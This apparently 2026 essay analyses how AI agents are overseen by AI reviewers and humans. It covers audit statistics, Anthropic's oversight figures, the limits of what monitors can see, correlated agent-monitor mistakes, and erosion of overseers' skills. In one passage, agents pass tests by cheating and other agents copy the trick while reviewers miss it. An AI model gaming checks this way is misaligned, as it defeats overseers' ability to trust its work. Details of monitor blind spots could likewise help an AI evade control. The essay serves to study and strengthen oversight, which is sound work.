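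Routine audits are less useful than the time spent on them suggests. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 daily actions are dangerous and the AI reviewer misses 17% of them, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test on real cases. About 1.7 dangerous actions a day would then get through. The 98 random audits a day in the example would include one of these about every 59 days, after some 480 hours of auditing, and the auditor would still have to recognise it. A month of clean audits, about 2,000 in all, would also prove little. By the rule of three, it would only rule out an average of more than 15 missed dangerous actions a day, which is already more than the ten that occur.

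Random audits are better than planted cases at finding common faults, such as a rule that the AI reviewer applies wrongly in one case out of 20. To learn how often the reviewer misses rare dangers, a company should spend much of its audit time on planted cases. If each takes ten minutes to write, 400 of them take 67 hours, about as long as eight days of audits. The company also needs to write new cases when it changes the agents, their tools or the AI reviewer.

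In the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, for example, biologists and computer scientists turn pieces of ordinary research, such as computing a summary statistic or updating a file of results, into tasks with criteria for success. They run the tasks with different agents, versions and prompts, then go through the outputs, logs and failures afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously.

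The tests people use to check an AI reviewer can also be wrong. Passi and Singh's cases include one with a flawed reference answer and another in which the prompt's wording changed what the task tested. A planted case with the wrong answer makes an AI reviewer look better or worse than it is. Finding such mistakes takes subject experts, whose time the company hoped to save by using AI.

Some upkeep can serve many users at once. When Anthropic improves auto mode's classifier, every developer who uses it benefits, so the human time per user may be tiny. But each company has to maintain its own local rules, because only it knows which of its databases are live.

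### Anthropic's measures of its own oversight

In September 2026 the company published figures on how well it oversees agents on its own systems, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It proposed three measures: coverage, the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor; review latency, how quickly the review happens; and the escalation rate. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary, gives these figures for August 2026:

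| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Agents active at once on the most-used internal platform | About 30,000 |
| Coverage | 100% |
| Actions blocked | 0.002% |
| Cases reviewed by people | About 50 a week |

If 30,000 agents are active day and night, there is one human review for every 100,000 agent hours. Even at an hour each, 50 reviews a week would occupy little more than one full-time employee. The formula's term for escalated cases is now close to zero, so nearly all the human time must go into upkeep, audits and the users' own checking, which these figures don't count.

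A low number of reviews could mean that agents rarely do anything dangerous, that the monitors rarely detect it, or that researchers have time for only 50 cases. Suppose agents do something seriously wrong 60 times in one week and 5,000 times in another, and the monitors detect 50 cases each week. The published figures could be identical, although the monitors would have detected 83% of cases in the first week and 1% in the second. Park lists what outsiders would need to verify the oversight, including detection rates for known misbehaviour and attacks by independent testers.

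Even with full coverage, individual monitors may see only part of the record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes monitors that examine records after the fact. One examined all the output from common agent set-ups when that output included the model's reasoning. Another, which also saw the prompts, examined a quarter of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents and only 0.2% of other internal traffic that used tools. A monitor that sees the output but not the prompt may be unable to tell whether the user asked for the action. A coverage figure is therefore much more informative if the company also states what each monitor can see.

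Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its own risk assessors' so that they can verify such figures. The evaluators will have few established standards to work from. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

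### When the reviewer shares the agent's mistake

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. If an agent and its monitor learned from similar data, they may misread the same instruction in the same way.

An average miss rate can hide this. Suppose half of an agent's dangerous actions come from misreading what the user wanted, and the reviewer misses 60% of those because it misreads the user in the same way. It misses 5% of the other dangerous actions. Its overall miss rate is 32.5%, but a test containing only attacks and leaked passwords would give a rate of 5%. The best planted cases are therefore mistakes that the company's own agents have made.

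Some evidence suggests that a model can usefully judge its own work. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess the safety of each conversation immediately after replying. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Since June, the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

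This makes it unlikely that a model simply can't detect harm in its own conversations. But Zhang and colleagues were looking for users with bad intentions, not for Claude's own errors, and a model that detects a malicious request may still miss its own wrong assumption. The 78% also measures agreement with another AI, so a harmful conversation that both failed to detect wouldn't count as a miss.

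A shared mistake would do more harm if it spread. If an agent passes its tests by cheating and the reviewer accepts the work, other agents that see it might copy the trick. Suppose each missed cheat leads to two more attempts. A reviewer that misses 17% of cheats would eventually let through about 1.5 for every one it missed at first, including that first one. At a miss rate of 50%, each missed cheat would lead to another on average, so the cheating would sustain itself.

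Copying between agents would also make errors cluster, so an auditor who finds one agent cheating should check the agents that worked alongside it before returning to the random sample.

In another post, *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, Neely (2026) recommends a second check by a different system. That should help if the two systems make different mistakes, but using another company's model doesn't guarantee that they will. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, AI reviewers from different model families still missed many of the planted errors, even with their findings combined. Test runs, permission limits and backups differ more clearly from the first check because they don't depend on how a model interprets the situation.

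### Does supervising agents erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Judging an agent's decision requires the skills to do the task oneself. People keep those skills by looking for evidence, considering alternatives and building up knowledge, but agents leave them fewer occasions to do this. As a result, people's judgement weakens and they come to rely on shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

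Developers commonly train models on human feedback. If overseers approve work they haven't understood, and developers train new agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve. The next overseers would then face errors that are harder to see, with less skill to find them.

An AI reviewer could speed up the loss, since it takes away routine checking as well as routine work. Someone who sees 200 difficult cases a day and none of the other 9,800 may lose their sense of what normal work looks like.

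This is a position paper, so the strength of its argument depends on the studies it collects, many of which are about people who use AI to do a task rather than people who supervise it. Some practice should help if skills fade because people stop doing the work, but if supervising itself erodes their skills, they would also need to supervise less.

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined with the software switched off. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size could be from about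 2 to 10 percentage points.

The cause is less certain. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. They may also have paid less attention when the software was off because they had got used to its help. Three months seems a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill. The result for patients is the same either way, but lapses in attention and loss of skill need different remedies.

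People who are still learning may lose more. In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised experiment in which 52 developers, most of them junior, learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is close to what an overseer of coding agents does. A short quiz can't show whether the difference lasts, but the developers who used AI learned less in the first place, rather than losing a skill they already had.

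Airline pilots have had this problem for longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. Their ability to read the instruments and steer by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight did worse on these mental tasks.

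That last finding supports one part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument and undermines another. The skills that faded were the ones an overseer needs most, but pilots who kept thinking about the flight while the automation flew seem to have retained them better. Supervising may do little damage to the skills of someone who actively follows the work, but an overseer who sees only isolated approval prompts has little to follow.

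Software engineers have noticed the same risk. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code. A security engineer described a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. The study did not measure whether skills had declined, and its reports date from August 2025, when the models needed more supervision than they do now.

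### Different skills, or the old ones?

People may not need to keep every skill a machine takes over. An overseer may no longer have to write code quickly if they can explain what the code should do and recognise when it doesn't do it. Hiring managers at Anthropic seem to agree, since Wilmers and colleagues found that they increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation.

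Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions also supports the reply. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers, but those who knew more about the task's subject succeeded more often. An accountant who wants a program to reconcile invoices may need to know accounting more than programming.

In that study, success meant that the person got what they set out to get, with evidence such as passing tests or committed work. A person can succeed by this measure without noticing a security hole or a wrong assumption that the tests don't cover. The accountant, for example, may get a working program and never find out that anyone on the network can read the invoices.

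Both kinds of knowledge matter in the fly laboratory. A biologist can see that a plot of a fly's legs is wrong without knowing how to program, and letting an agent write the code doesn't weaken that knowledge. But somebody has to know the conventions of both Python and MATLAB to suspect the one-frame shift between them. People usually learn such conventions by making the mistake themselves.

The reply is therefore strongest for skills that a machine can check, such as correct syntax, and weakest for the experience people need to know where to look. It also leaves open how people will gain that experience. Junior technical jobs have become a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, according to Wilmers and colleagues, and some of the experienced staff interviewed in 2025 said that junior colleagues asked them fewer questions. A company can rely for years on people who learned the work before agents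 arrived, but it will eventually have to train their replacements.

### Practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to rotate overseers and preserve their skills in the subject. There is some evidence that doing the task by hand helps, at least for a while. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy repeated the flight simulation in which people had to notice when an automatic system failed to correct engine faults. Some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. Afterwards, they caught significantly more of the system's failures than participants whose engine task had stayed automated throughout.

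Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the exercise probably restored attention or reminded people what a fault looked like. Either effect would still help an overseer. Evidence that regular practice preserves judgement over months or years is harder to find, and none of these studies tested this on people who supervise AI agents. A proper trial would randomly assign some overseers to a day of unassisted work each fortnight, then compare how many planted errors they and the other overseers caught after six months.

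People also have to practice the right skill. Casner's pilots could still steer, so more time at the controls would have done little to improve their navigation. For an overseer of coding agents, finding the cause of a failure without help is probably better practice than writing routine functions.

In the worked example, if the reviewers spent a tenth of their working time on practice, the company would need about 2.5 more hours a day, compared with the 33 it saves. In that time they could check about 440 ordinary actions at 20 seconds each, without seeing the AI reviewer's verdicts. The company could then compare their decisions with the AI reviewer's and investigate the disagreements, so the practice would also help to check the AI.
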